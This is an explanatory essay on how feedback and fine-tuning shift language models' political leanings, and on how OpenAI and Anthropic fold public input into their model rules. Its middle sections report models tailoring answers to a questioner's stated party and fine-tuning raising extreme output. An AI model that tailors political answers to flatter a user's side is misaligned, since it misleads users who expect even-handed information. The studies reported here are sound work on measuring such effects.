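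A shared model can also give different answers to users from different parties. In another test, the researchers trained one copy of each model on equal amounts of feedback from both parties and stated the user's party in every example. Mistral then gave self-described Democrats and Republicans different answers on about 19–24% of new questions, while Qwen did so on only 3–4%. These figures are exploratory because they come from one run per model. Still, a developer could train a single model on everyone's feedback and end up with something close to two sets of political answers.

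Pooling feedback within one company doesn't help much if different companies attract different groups of users. The researchers simulated a market of 5,000 users and four models, in which users preferred models close to their own politics and each model moved towards its users' politics. Under the main settings, small initial differences between the models grew, and the models mostly kept their original order from left to right. Giving all four models the same pooled feedback suppressed this growth. But whether the differences grow depends on how strongly users notice and care about a model's politics, and the results of the human experiment are consistent with both outcomes.

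### From economics to crime and taste

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) reports that even training on technical answers about economics can shift a model's answers on other subjects. The researchers fine-tuned three versions of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, on answers to 200 technical economics questions. One version learned right-leaning answers, another left-leaning answers, and a third balanced ones. On crime, the environment and cultural taste, the first version's answers also moved to the right and the second's to the left.

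The researchers call the reach of such a change its breadth. A language model scored answers from 0 for right-leaning to 1 for left-leaning, and the researchers then calculated

shift = average score after training − average score before training

for each topic. A topic adds to the breadth if its shift is reliably different from zero. Left-leaning training produced a shift of 0.24 on new economics questions, 0.19 on criminal justice, 0.18 on the environment and 0.21 on cultural taste. The effect was thus almost as large on unrelated topics as on economics itself.

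Their second measure, amplification, is the difference between the effects of fine-tuning a model and of showing the original model five of the training examples in its prompt. Negative numbers in the table are shifts to the right.

| | Right-leaning answers | Left-leaning answers |
|---|---|---|
| New economics questions, examples in the prompt | −0.21 | +0.17 |
| New economics questions, fine-tuned | −0.26 | +0.24 |
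| Ten other topics, examples in the prompt | −0.01 | about +0.15 |
| Ten other topics, fine-tuned | about −0.2 | about +0.2 |

Graham and colleagues suggest prompting as a low-compute way to preview the effects of fine-tuning. This would have worked reasonably well for the left-leaning answers. For the right-leaning ones, it would have shown a developer almost no spread beyond economics, so the spread after fine-tuning would have been a surprise.

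The basic finding held up under several checks. When three other language models scored the same answers, their scores correlated with the original ones at 0.98 or above. On OpinionQA, which needs no scoring model, the researchers subtracted GPT-4.1's closeness to Republicans from its closeness to Democrats. The difference was 0.047 before training, 0.008 after right-leaning training and 0.072 after left-leaning training. The researchers also used the Wahl-O-Mat, a questionnaire that matches German voters to parties. The original model agreed most with the Greens, and the left-trained version with Die Linke, a party further to the left. The right-trained version still agreed most with the Greens, though its agreement fell from 86% to 75%. On these two tests, training on right-leaning economics made a left-leaning model more moderate but not conservative.

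Text written by people had a similar effect. Versions trained on published explanations from right-leaning and left-leaning think tanks shifted by 0.07 to the right and 0.11 to the left, respectively. This spread is less surprising because the texts were openly political.

Other results make it harder to say that the model has inferred a worldview. The balanced economics answers also moved GPT-4.1 to the right. The researchers conclude that such answers have right-leaning implications compared with the model's usual ones, but the even-handed examples may also have pulled a left-leaning model towards the middle. When the team repeated the experiment on Gemma-3 12B, an open Google model, balanced answers shifted it 0.060 to the right and right-leaning answers only 0.039. The slant of the answers can't explain that model's rightward shift, although left-leaning answers moved it 0.087 to the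 left. Developers therefore can't assume that training on carefully balanced material will leave a model's politics unchanged.

Some of the spread looks like simple word association. The researchers asked the GPT-4.1 versions non-political questions about physical directions, such as whether to turn left or right at a fork, or whether to stir clockwise. The original model chose the "right" option 47% of the time, the right-trained version 54%, and the left-trained version 42%.

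Training also seems to have weakened the model's restraint in general. Right-leaning training raised a score for extreme content from 0.09 to 0.28 on prompts designed to draw out far-right views, and from 0.11 to 0.31 on far-left prompts. A shift to the right alone would not easily explain the second increase.

Developers rarely train a model only on 200 examples of one kind. When Graham and colleagues mixed in an equal number of general-purpose examples, the left-leaning shift halved, from 0.20 to 0.10, but remained reliable on all ten topics. The right-leaning shift fell to 0.02 and was reliable on only two topics. Mixing in other data therefore helps, but more of the left-leaning shift remained, so a balanced set of contributions could still produce a model that leans left.

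*Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) suggests a possible mechanism. The researchers trained left-leaning and right-leaning versions of four small models on each of six topics, then looked for neurons, the model's basic computing units, whose activity differed most between the versions. About 4% of neurons differed on all six topics. When the researchers copied the activity of these neurons from a right-trained version into the original model, its answers shifted to the right on all topics. Copying the activity of neurons specific to one topic mostly affected answers on that topic. So these models contain something like a general political setting, which training on any one issue can change. Freezing the general neurons during training reduced the spread to other topics by only 20% on average,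 so they don't fully explain it.

Spread between topics isn't always harmful, and it may have contributed to the gains across topics in Jo's survey training. But a tendency that extends a representative sample's views to new questions would also extend those of a one-sided group.

### Sports teams and a failed prediction

*Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) tested whether a model would pick up political views from training data even further removed from politics. Terry trained two versions of Qwen2.5-32B to name favourite sports teams, using just under 100 examples for each. One version learned to favour teams from the American South, and the other learned to favour teams from coastal states. Terry predicted that the southern version would become more conservative and the coastal version more liberal.

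He asked both versions nine preset questions, each answered with a rating from 0 to 9. They covered gay marriage, abortion, gun rights, immigration, the immigration enforcement agency ICE, social welfare, climate change and the two main parties. The two versions gave answers similar to each other's but quite different from the original model's. Both supported gun rights more than the original did, and both supported abortion. The original model almost always rated its support for gay marriage at 9, whereas both trained versions occasionally rated theirs at 1. Both often rated their support for ICE at 0, while the original rated its support at 5.

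The models' explanations didn't clarify their ratings. When asked to justify a rating of 1 for gay marriage, the southern version sometimes defended the rating, sometimes argued for marriage equality, and sometimes replied, "My response should have been a 9". Terry suggests that the training may simply have taught the models to express opinions, since the original model usually denies having any. The models may also have become less coherent and begun to produce noise. A third version, trained to name a favourite colour or food, would help separate these possibilities from any effect of sport.

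If Terry had trained only the southern version and asked only about guns, the model would clearly have seemed to absorb conservative politics from football. The coastal version shows that this conclusion would have been wrong. A change in political answers after training is weak evidence of ideology unless training in the opposite direction produces the opposite change. Törnberg's and Graham's experiments mostly pass this test, though the balanced answers in Graham's show that opposite training doesn't always move a model in opposite directions from its starting point.

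Training on musical taste gave a different result from training on sport. Graham and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 100 short answers that favoured country music, and its answers to the German questionnaire then agreed most with those of the AfD, the party furthest to the right. This may be because Terry's examples contained only team names, whereas the answers about music also expressed attitudes, for instance about which lyrics children should hear. The two experiments also used different models, so this explanation is a guess.

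### Real raters judging tone

The experiments so far used simulated raters or prepared answers. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. The raters judged answers to prompts about gender on five qualities, including toxicity (rude, threatening or disrespectful language) and emotional awareness (whether the answer recognises the user's feelings). These ratings are closer to preferences about behaviour than to political opinions.

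On a typical quality, about 85% of the answers received different ratings from at least two people. Conservatives had 27% greater odds than liberals of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, but political leaning made no detectable difference to ratings of toxicity.

The researchers then trained separate models on different groups' ratings, using equal numbers of ratings from the groups in each comparison. They repeated this with seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings. Models trained on White raters' and Black raters' ratings differed by 4.7 points on the same measure. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.4 points lower on toxicity than models trained on men's.

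Ali and colleagues call these changes improvements, but that depends on who judges the answers, and in this case the judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Two human experts agreed with its scores 85% of the time on a sample of 50, but that is little evidence of whether liberals and conservatives would accept how it scored emotional awareness. No one asked either group to rate the finished models.

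Differences between the groups didn't detectably spread from one quality to the other. For example, models trained on liberals' and conservatives' ratings of emotional awareness had similar toxicity. This doesn't necessarily contradict the findings on economics and party politics, because the qualities themselves were connected. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings raised emotional awareness by 0.068, nearly as much as training on emotional awareness directly (0.083). A model can therefore generalize good manners from one quality to another without carrying over the small differences between groups of raters. The study measured only two outcomes, neither of them political, so it can't show whether the liberal-trained models would have answered a question about immigration differently.

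The treatment of disagreement had a larger effect than the choice of group. The researchers combined the ratings of each answer in five ways and measured how much training reduced toxicity:

| Treatment of the ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Use only the first rater | −0.146 |
| Keep only answers on which all raters agree | −0.039 |

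Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Part of the advantage could come from having more training data, since answers had about three ratings each on average. But averaging the ratings, which leaves one per answer as majority voting does, worked almost as well as keeping them all. Unlike a majority vote, an average moves slightly towards a lone dissenter's rating. The weak result for requiring full agreement is less informative because that method discards most of the data.

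The first two methods gave some weight to a dissenting rater's objection, but lower toxicity doesn't show that the resulting model represented people better. The experiment didn't test whether dissenters preferred that model or whether it was fairer to people of different politics.

Two features of the study could introduce a political slant that it wasn't designed to detect. The extended version of the paper (2025) lists 587 raters who were liberal or rather liberal and only 208 who were conservative or rather conservative. The researchers balanced the groups when they compared them, but a developer who pooled all the ratings would have nearly three liberals for every conservative. The model that wrote the answers was sometimes instructed to respond as a Republican voter or a believer in patriarchy, and at other times to be empathetic or promote equality. It was never instructed to respond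 as a Democratic voter. If the Republican answers tended to get worse ratings, a model trained on those ratings could learn to avoid sounding Republican, even though the raters thought they were judging only politeness.

### From strong contrasts to ordinary feedback

A 90-to-10 split is far more one-sided than any in the companion experiment on choosing a chatbot, where Democrats' and Republicans' choices differed by about 10 percentage points at first and 20 later. If the parties were equal in size, and 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans chose a model, its audience would split 60 to 40. Törnberg and colleagues chose the stronger contrast to make any effect visible, and they say it doesn't estimate what happens to commercial models.

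Ordinary feedback is also less political than simulated feedback. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) examined two widely used preference datasets and found that the preferred and rejected answers usually took similar positions and differed mostly in things like length and tone. Training small Llama and Qwen models on this data changed their positions on subjects like immigration and abortion relatively little.

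When the researchers instead created pairs of answers with opposite positions, the result depended on the training method. Direct preference optimisation raised a Llama model's support for immigration by 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1. A related method, SimPO, moved it by 0.15. PPO, a reinforcement-learning method often used in RLHF, didn't move it at all, because it penalises the model for straying from its starting point. A weaker penalty allowed more movement. Törnberg's experiment combined direct preference optimisation with pairs chosen for their political contrast, the conditions under which feedback has the most influence.

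If feedback barely changes a model's politics, one-sided raters do less damage, but a representative sample of citizens also has less power to correct an existing lean. Bhatia and colleagues found that the earlier fine-tuning stage mostly sets a model's positions, even when its examples are meant to teach the model to follow instructions. After training on one such dataset, a Llama model was neutral on immigration much more often, while another dataset made it more supportive. A public chatbot's political outlook may therefore be settled before citizens rate any of its answers.

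*PRISM-X* (2026) describes PRISM, a larger collection of real feedback in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to language models and chose between their replies. The participants are disproportionately White, Western and English-speaking, although the British and American samples each include 300 people matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Before the conversations, each participant briefly described how an AI should behave and, separately, wrote about their own values. A researcher could therefore train models on the choices of people who want the same behaviour but hold different values, and test whether the models still reflect those values.

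## Who decides what the public's answers change

Researchers running an experiment can train a model on whatever answers the public gives, but a company with a commercial chatbot can decline to follow some of them. OpenAI has described in some detail how it used a survey to write new rules for its models, and which of the public's wishes it did not adopt.

### From rankings to proposals

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI released the first draft in May 2024 and gave the public two weeks to comment on it (*Introducing the Model Spec*, 2024). The company then ran pilot studies with about 1,000 people, but said in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) that these were "not reflecting broad perspectives yet".

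OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a fuller study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. OpenAI describes them as varied in age, gender, race, education and use of AI, but does not list politics.

OpenAI's researchers selected prompts on which people might reasonably disagree about the best reply, and supplied four replies to each. Three came from a model told to represent different opinions about how to answer, and the fourth came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model of the time. Each participant ranked the replies to between 5 and 20 prompts and gave reasons, without reading the Model Spec.

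To compare these rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI gave the document to another of its models, GPT-5 Thinking, and had it rank the same replies. People agreed with this "Model Spec Ranker" about 80% of the time on average. OpenAI concluded that the public largely agrees with the Spec.

The figure doesn't fully support that conclusion. The ranker had learned from human preferences in earlier training, and OpenAI acknowledges that this probably affected how it interpreted the document. Under the Spec, for example, models should fulfil requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum", but that doesn't settle which of four replies to a political question is best. The ranker may then rely on what people usually like. Running the same model without the Spec would show how much of the agreement comes from the document, but OpenAI reports no such test.

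The average also doesn't show where people disagreed. Agreement was high on honesty, admitting uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreement was concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. If 90% of the prompts had 84% agreement and the most contentious 10% had only 44%, the average would still be 80%.

OpenAI's researchers tried two ways of turning the gaps into proposed changes to the Spec. In one, a language model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes, and kept those that made the ranker agree more with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the changes, and a language model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, such as that participants would want a chatbot to recognise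 an indirect sign of suicidal intent, but reading responses by hand is not feasible with a million participants.

Both methods looked for preferences that participants shared. OpenAI left disagreements among participants for future research, although a single ideology is most likely to cause trouble where people disagree. OpenAI also didn't show participants the final proposals, so it can't be sure it understood what they wanted.

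### What OpenAI adopted and what it held back

Staff then reviewed the proposals internally, weighing them against safety policy, product changes already under way, and risks that participants couldn't see from a single prompt. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary of the study, gives the wording of one change that passed. The Spec had allowed "general persuasive political content" as long as it didn't exploit the particular traits of a person or group to manipulate them. The new wording specifies content for a broad or unspecified audience and adds that the rule applies regardless of the topic, politician, party or campaign involved.

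Under this rule, a model should help with a speech for a Republican candidate as readily as with one for a Democrat. The rule is about how the model behaves, not whether either candidate's positions are right. OpenAI counted changes like this as clarifications if participants wanted something the Spec's principles already allowed but its wording left unclear.

Two areas in which participants wanted more permissive rules didn't get through:

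| What participants wanted | OpenAI's decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| More political content tailored to particular audiences | Not adopted | Risk of individualised political targeting on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Fits the company's own aims, but needs more research and safeguards |

On erotica, the company and the public broadly agreed about the aim, and the delay was over how to carry it out. On tailored political content, the company decided against what many participants wanted. *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), from the small AI news site LLMBase, also reports the change on political content and the two areas held back.

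OpenAI has a serious reason for refusing tailored content. A participant who ranks replies to one prompt sees one leaflet for one group of voters, but a chatbot could write a different leaflet for every voter in a country. The field experiment by Velez and colleagues suggests that even a single conversation can persuade. Still, OpenAI could have explained the risk to participants and asked them again. If they had changed their minds, the rule would have had their informed support. If not, OpenAI would have known that it was overruling a considered view.

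The public's influence also depends on a rule's rank in the Model Spec's chain of command, where some rules are fixed and others are defaults that users or developers can change. OpenAI says that public input is less likely to change higher-ranked rules, especially those at the top level, which the company reserves for itself. Citizens therefore have the most influence over settings that a user could change anyway. That influence still matters because many users never change a default.

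### Fifteen thousand criteria

In January 2026 OpenAI released more answers from the same participants. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria for judging replies to them. For each prompt, participants rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own.

One prompt asks whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. On average, participants approved of a criterion for presenting arguments on both sides and disapproved of one for taking "a clear, one-sided stance". On other prompts, their wishes conflicted. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, a criterion for avoiding religious commentary unless asked and one for including relevant Islamic context both had positive average ratings, though no reply can fully satisfy both.

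The researchers therefore published the data in two forms. The full version keeps conflicting criteria. The short version merges similar criteria, then keeps up to four that have the highest average ratings and don't conflict. It keeps the request for thorough pros and cons on basic income, but drops both conflicting criteria on polygyny. Hitzig and colleagues say the short version often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among the participants.

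On average, about 17 people judged each prompt, so the dominant perspective may be due to chance. If 55% of the wider group preferred a balanced answer and 45% a one-sided one, most people in a random sample of 17 would prefer the one-sided answer about a third of the time. If US residents made up a third of the raters on every prompt, only about six of them judged the question about the US economy.

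The scoring rule for the full version has political effects of its own. A reply earns points for each criterion it meets, equal to

average rating × (number of raters)^¼,

and the researchers then divide the total by the highest score possible for that prompt. The fourth root gives more weight to criteria with more raters, but only a little more. These examples show the points before that division:

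| Criterion | Raters | Average rating | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One participant's own idea, rated 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| A ready-made idea that everyone rates 5 | 16 | 5 | 10 |
| A ready-made idea that half rate 10 and half rate −10 | 16 | 0 | 0 |

One enthusiast can count for as much in the score as 16 people who mildly agree. This happens often, because participants didn't see each other's suggestions and each one was rated only by the participant who wrote it. Each prompt had about 15 criteria, only six of them ready-made, so most probably had a single rater. An idea that splits people evenly earns nothing, just like one that nobody cares about, so the score is least informative about the most divisive disputes.

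### Whose values survive the summary

Some criteria in the short version are preferences about behaviour, but others contain political or moral opinions. One prompt comes from a parent who wants help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay", without saying what those beliefs are. The short version requires the model to keep a neutral tone and avoid personal opinions, and also to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally and socially legitimate as heterosexual ones. A parent whose religion teaches otherwise would not consider such a reply neutral.

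Participants wanted replies to the question about polygyny to cover both the effects on gender equality and the Islamic context, which would explain why people in rural Senegal accept the practice. The summary keeps only gender equality.

These two summaries lean the same way, but the basic-income one is more mixed. It warns against implying that poorer people are lazy, which the left might particularly welcome. It also requires the model to discuss whether payments discourage work, which the right might welcome more. But in that discussion, the model must mention how a small payment could preserve the incentive to work, which is an argument for one version of the policy. The researchers picked these prompts to illustrate the dataset, so the prompts don't show how often the short version leans either way.

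Hitzig and colleagues tested whether the scores predict people's choices. They recruited 982 people, of whom 685 had taken part before, and had them rank three replies to each of a subset of 140 prompts. Participants preferred the higher-scoring reply a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Part of the error is unavoidable. If 65 people in 100 prefer reply A to reply B, even a perfect score is wrong about the other 35. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking more often, for about 75% of pairs.

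The full and short versions agreed on how to rank about 90% of pairs of replies, but this is only weak evidence that dropping minority criteria does little harm. All three replies in the test were versions of the one the crowd had originally liked best: the original, a rewrite that followed the criteria, and a rewrite for general quality. A reply that mainly appealed to a minority had little chance of being among them. A fairer test would include such replies and check whether the short version ranks them lower than the full one does.

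OpenAI presents CoVal as a tool for research and examining models, and doesn't treat a high score as proof of good behaviour. Its researchers also accept a point critics of public input often make: "There is no single 'correct' way to aggregate preferences".

### The companies' rules in late 2026

Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final version, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Public feedback is one regular source of changes, along with problems found in testing, new safety policies and new products. OpenAI reports that outside feedback has led to many changes, but people outside the company have no vote.

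OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. People with very different politics could endorse all five. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that these values often conflict, so a model's behaviour depends mostly on how they are traded off. He found the new version similar in substance to the old one, with the chain of command essentially unchanged.

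The new version keeps objectivity as a default. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users and developers can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not assume they want one just because it thinks they would like it. So a user who asks for the case for a basic income should get it, but a user who mentions being a conservative and then asks whether the policy would work should get the same balanced answer as anyone else. The rule addresses a real fault, since Törnberg and Schimmel found that models changed their answers when questioners stated their politics.

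OpenAI has also promised never to deliberately compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT, through system messages, the standing instructions that users don't normally see. Mowshowitz reports that this group of commitments is unchanged. The promise doesn't cover slant that a model may pick up in training without anyone intending it.

A written rule also doesn't guarantee the behaviour. *SpecEval* (2025) used language models to judge how well 16 models followed their developers' published rules. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 complied 79% of the time on average, but did worse on avoiding political manipulation. OpenAI's models did better at presenting varied political opinions. These models are now old, but OpenAI still says its current ones don't fully follow the Spec.

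Anthropic's constitution, which the company rewrote in January 2026, takes a similar position on politics. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, avoid loaded terms, and not volunteer opinions on the most divisive issues. It should also be able to argue for a view in words that people who hold it would accept, which resembles Stray's equal-approval standard. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should state it plainly even if some people dislike it.

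Anthropic's staff wrote the document with comments from outside experts and earlier Claude models, and the public didn't vote on it. The company did take a principle about disability rights from its 2023 experiment with a public constitution and add it to Claude's constitution in 2024. As at OpenAI, employees decided which of the public's principles to adopt.

OpenAI is again inviting comments, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that it has asked the public where they disagree with the balance in the new version. An open invitation tends to attract people with strong views and spare time, so the replies can reveal problems in the text but can't show how many people share a complaint.

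### The argument that no procedure is neutral

A sceptic could conclude from all this that public input only disguises the developer's values. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Someone has to choose who takes part, what they are asked, how their answers are combined, and which results are off limits.
2. Each of these choices favours some outlooks over others.
3. So the trained model carries the values of the people who made the choices.

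Someone has to decide how to consult the public and what its answers will change. In its 2025 study, OpenAI chose the participants, the prompts, the replies and the model that interpreted the Spec, then decided which proposals to accept. Handing these decisions to an outside body would only change who makes them. A government could draw participants by lot from a national register to prevent officials from favouring anyone, but it would first have to decide that the relevant public is the population of one country. Citizens could vote on the procedure, but someone would first have to decide how to run that vote.

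The same regress arises in elections, and countries stop it by relying on institutions that most people already accept. Voters don't redesign the electoral system before each election, because a parliament or constitution has already settled it. AI developers have no comparable institution. A company can appoint an independent panel, but it can ignore the panel's decisions unless they are binding.

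How much a choice favours one outlook depends on the question. Small choices can decide the result on political opinions, as the extra drafts did in the earlier basic-income example. They may hardly matter when nearly everyone wants the same behaviour, as with the rules on medical advice that both parties supported.

A developer can therefore test this part of the argument by repeating its calculations with different weights, aggregation rules and cut-offs, and can publish which results change. If a principle appears in every reasonable version, no single choice produced it. But every version uses the same questions, so the test can't detect what they leave out. If no question mentions religion, changing the weights won't show what religious people want from a chatbot.

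The conclusion is the weakest step, because a choice can favour an outlook that the chooser doesn't hold. OpenAI required participants to read English, which probably made those from countries such as Chile or Mexico more educated than the average there. The company presumably did this for convenience, not because it thinks educated people have better values. The requirement gave it influence over the result without necessarily expressing its beliefs.

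The sceptic can reply that values also enter unintentionally. People who share a background tend to find the same prompts interesting and the same objections unreasonable, so many small decisions can lean the same way. Language models that summarise the answers can also slant the summaries. This is plausible, and it is a reason to have people of different politics check each step. But the leanings need not add up, since some may cancel out.

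A company's values can enter most directly at the final review, because staff see each proposal before they decide on it. When OpenAI refused to allow more tailored political content, it replaced the participants' judgement with its own. But this decision restricts both parties equally, and no one could use it to predict the model's view of gun control or carbon taxes. To show that a company was imposing an ideology, a critic would need to find a pattern of decisions that favoured one side. No one could look for such a pattern unless the company published every proposal and its decision on each one.

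### Accepting a result one dislikes

Another reply is that a procedure can be fair without being neutral in its effects. People who vote for a losing party usually accept the winner as legitimate. They had an equal vote, knew the rules in advance, and can try again at the next election. Gabriel's proposal to look for principles that people with different beliefs can accept as fair also depends on fairness being possible without neutral effects. Most participants thought the moral graph built by Klingefjord and colleagues treated their own value fairly, which offers some support for this reply.

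OpenAI's study only partly meets these conditions. The company published its data and explained why it turned down the two most prominent requests, so outsiders can criticise its decisions. But participants didn't approve the final wording, and the company could still reject a result after seeing it. Few people would accept an election whose result the government could reject. OpenAI lists legitimacy among the study's limitations, because people may find it hard to understand or trust a process with so many automated parts.

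People who lose every time are also less likely to accept the outcome. A religious conservative who finds that the criteria on marriage, sex education and abortion all go against their views is unlikely to be satisfied by having had an equal say in each decision. In national politics, such a minority can form alliances and win on other issues. Survey participants cannot bargain, so the developer would have to protect minorities through the aggregation rule or by recording their positions.

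Some people will reject any vote, however fair the count. For example, someone who believes that abortion is murder may think no majority has the right to decide how a chatbot discusses it. A fair procedure can give such people reasons and a hearing, but it can't guarantee their agreement.

The sceptic's argument also applies to every alternative. A developer that ignores the public relies on its own employees instead, and still chooses the questions and the limits. If the lack of a neutral procedure is a reason not to ask 1,000 citizens, it is at least as strong a reason not to ask 50 employees. The useful comparison is of the two groups' biases and how easily outsiders can see and correct them.

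OpenAI also raises the possibility of offering several sets of defaults that reflect different perspectives. Users could then choose a conservative, liberal or religious version of the same model, and fewer questions would need one answer for everyone. Someone would still have to decide which versions to offer and which limits apply to all of them. Each version might also have a single, consistent ideology, though users would have chosen it knowingly.

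### When a government sets the standard

An elected government might seem to have a better claim than a company to decide what counts as neutral. In July 2025 the US president signed an order against "woke AI". According to Briefly's short news summary, *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, the order requires AI systems bought by the federal government to show "ideological neutrality" and "truth seeking".

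The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma that models must not favour. Many conservatives would call this a correction of an existing bias, while many liberals would say that a neutrality rule is not neutral if its example of bias comes from one side. A later administration could name a different example and keep the rest of the wording. An elected government has the authority to choose, but its choice still favours some outlooks over others.

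The order applies only to federal purchases, and vendors can meet part of it by disclosing documents such as their models' specifications. It could still affect ordinary users, because training one model for everyone is cheaper than training a separate one for the government. One of OpenAI's three stated goals for the Model Spec is to maintain the company's "license to operate", so a developer has reasons to listen to officials as well as survey participants.

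A law requiring all chatbots to be balanced would face a stronger objection under the First Amendment, which restricts the US government's power to control speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media feeds, the Supreme Court's majority reasoned that the government may not alter a private company's editorial choices to achieve what it considers a better balance of views. A developer could argue that training a chatbot involves similar choices, and could cite a published constitution or Model Spec as evidence of them. The government could answer that no employee chooses the words of a particular reply, so the reply isn't the company's speech. The government has more freedom to set requirements for the chatbots it buys, but it can't use a contract to control what a supplier says elsewhere.

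The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive business practices, can act even against companies that sell nothing to the government. An executive order in December 2025 told the agency to explain how that law applies to AI models, and the FTC proposed a policy statement in July 2026. Such a statement explains how the agency reads existing law but doesn't by itself create new duties. The First Amendment gives companies less protection here because it doesn't cover misleading commercial claims. A developer that openly sold a conservative or liberal chatbot would have a stronger defence than one that secretly favoured a party while advertising its chatbot as neutral or trained on the public's values.
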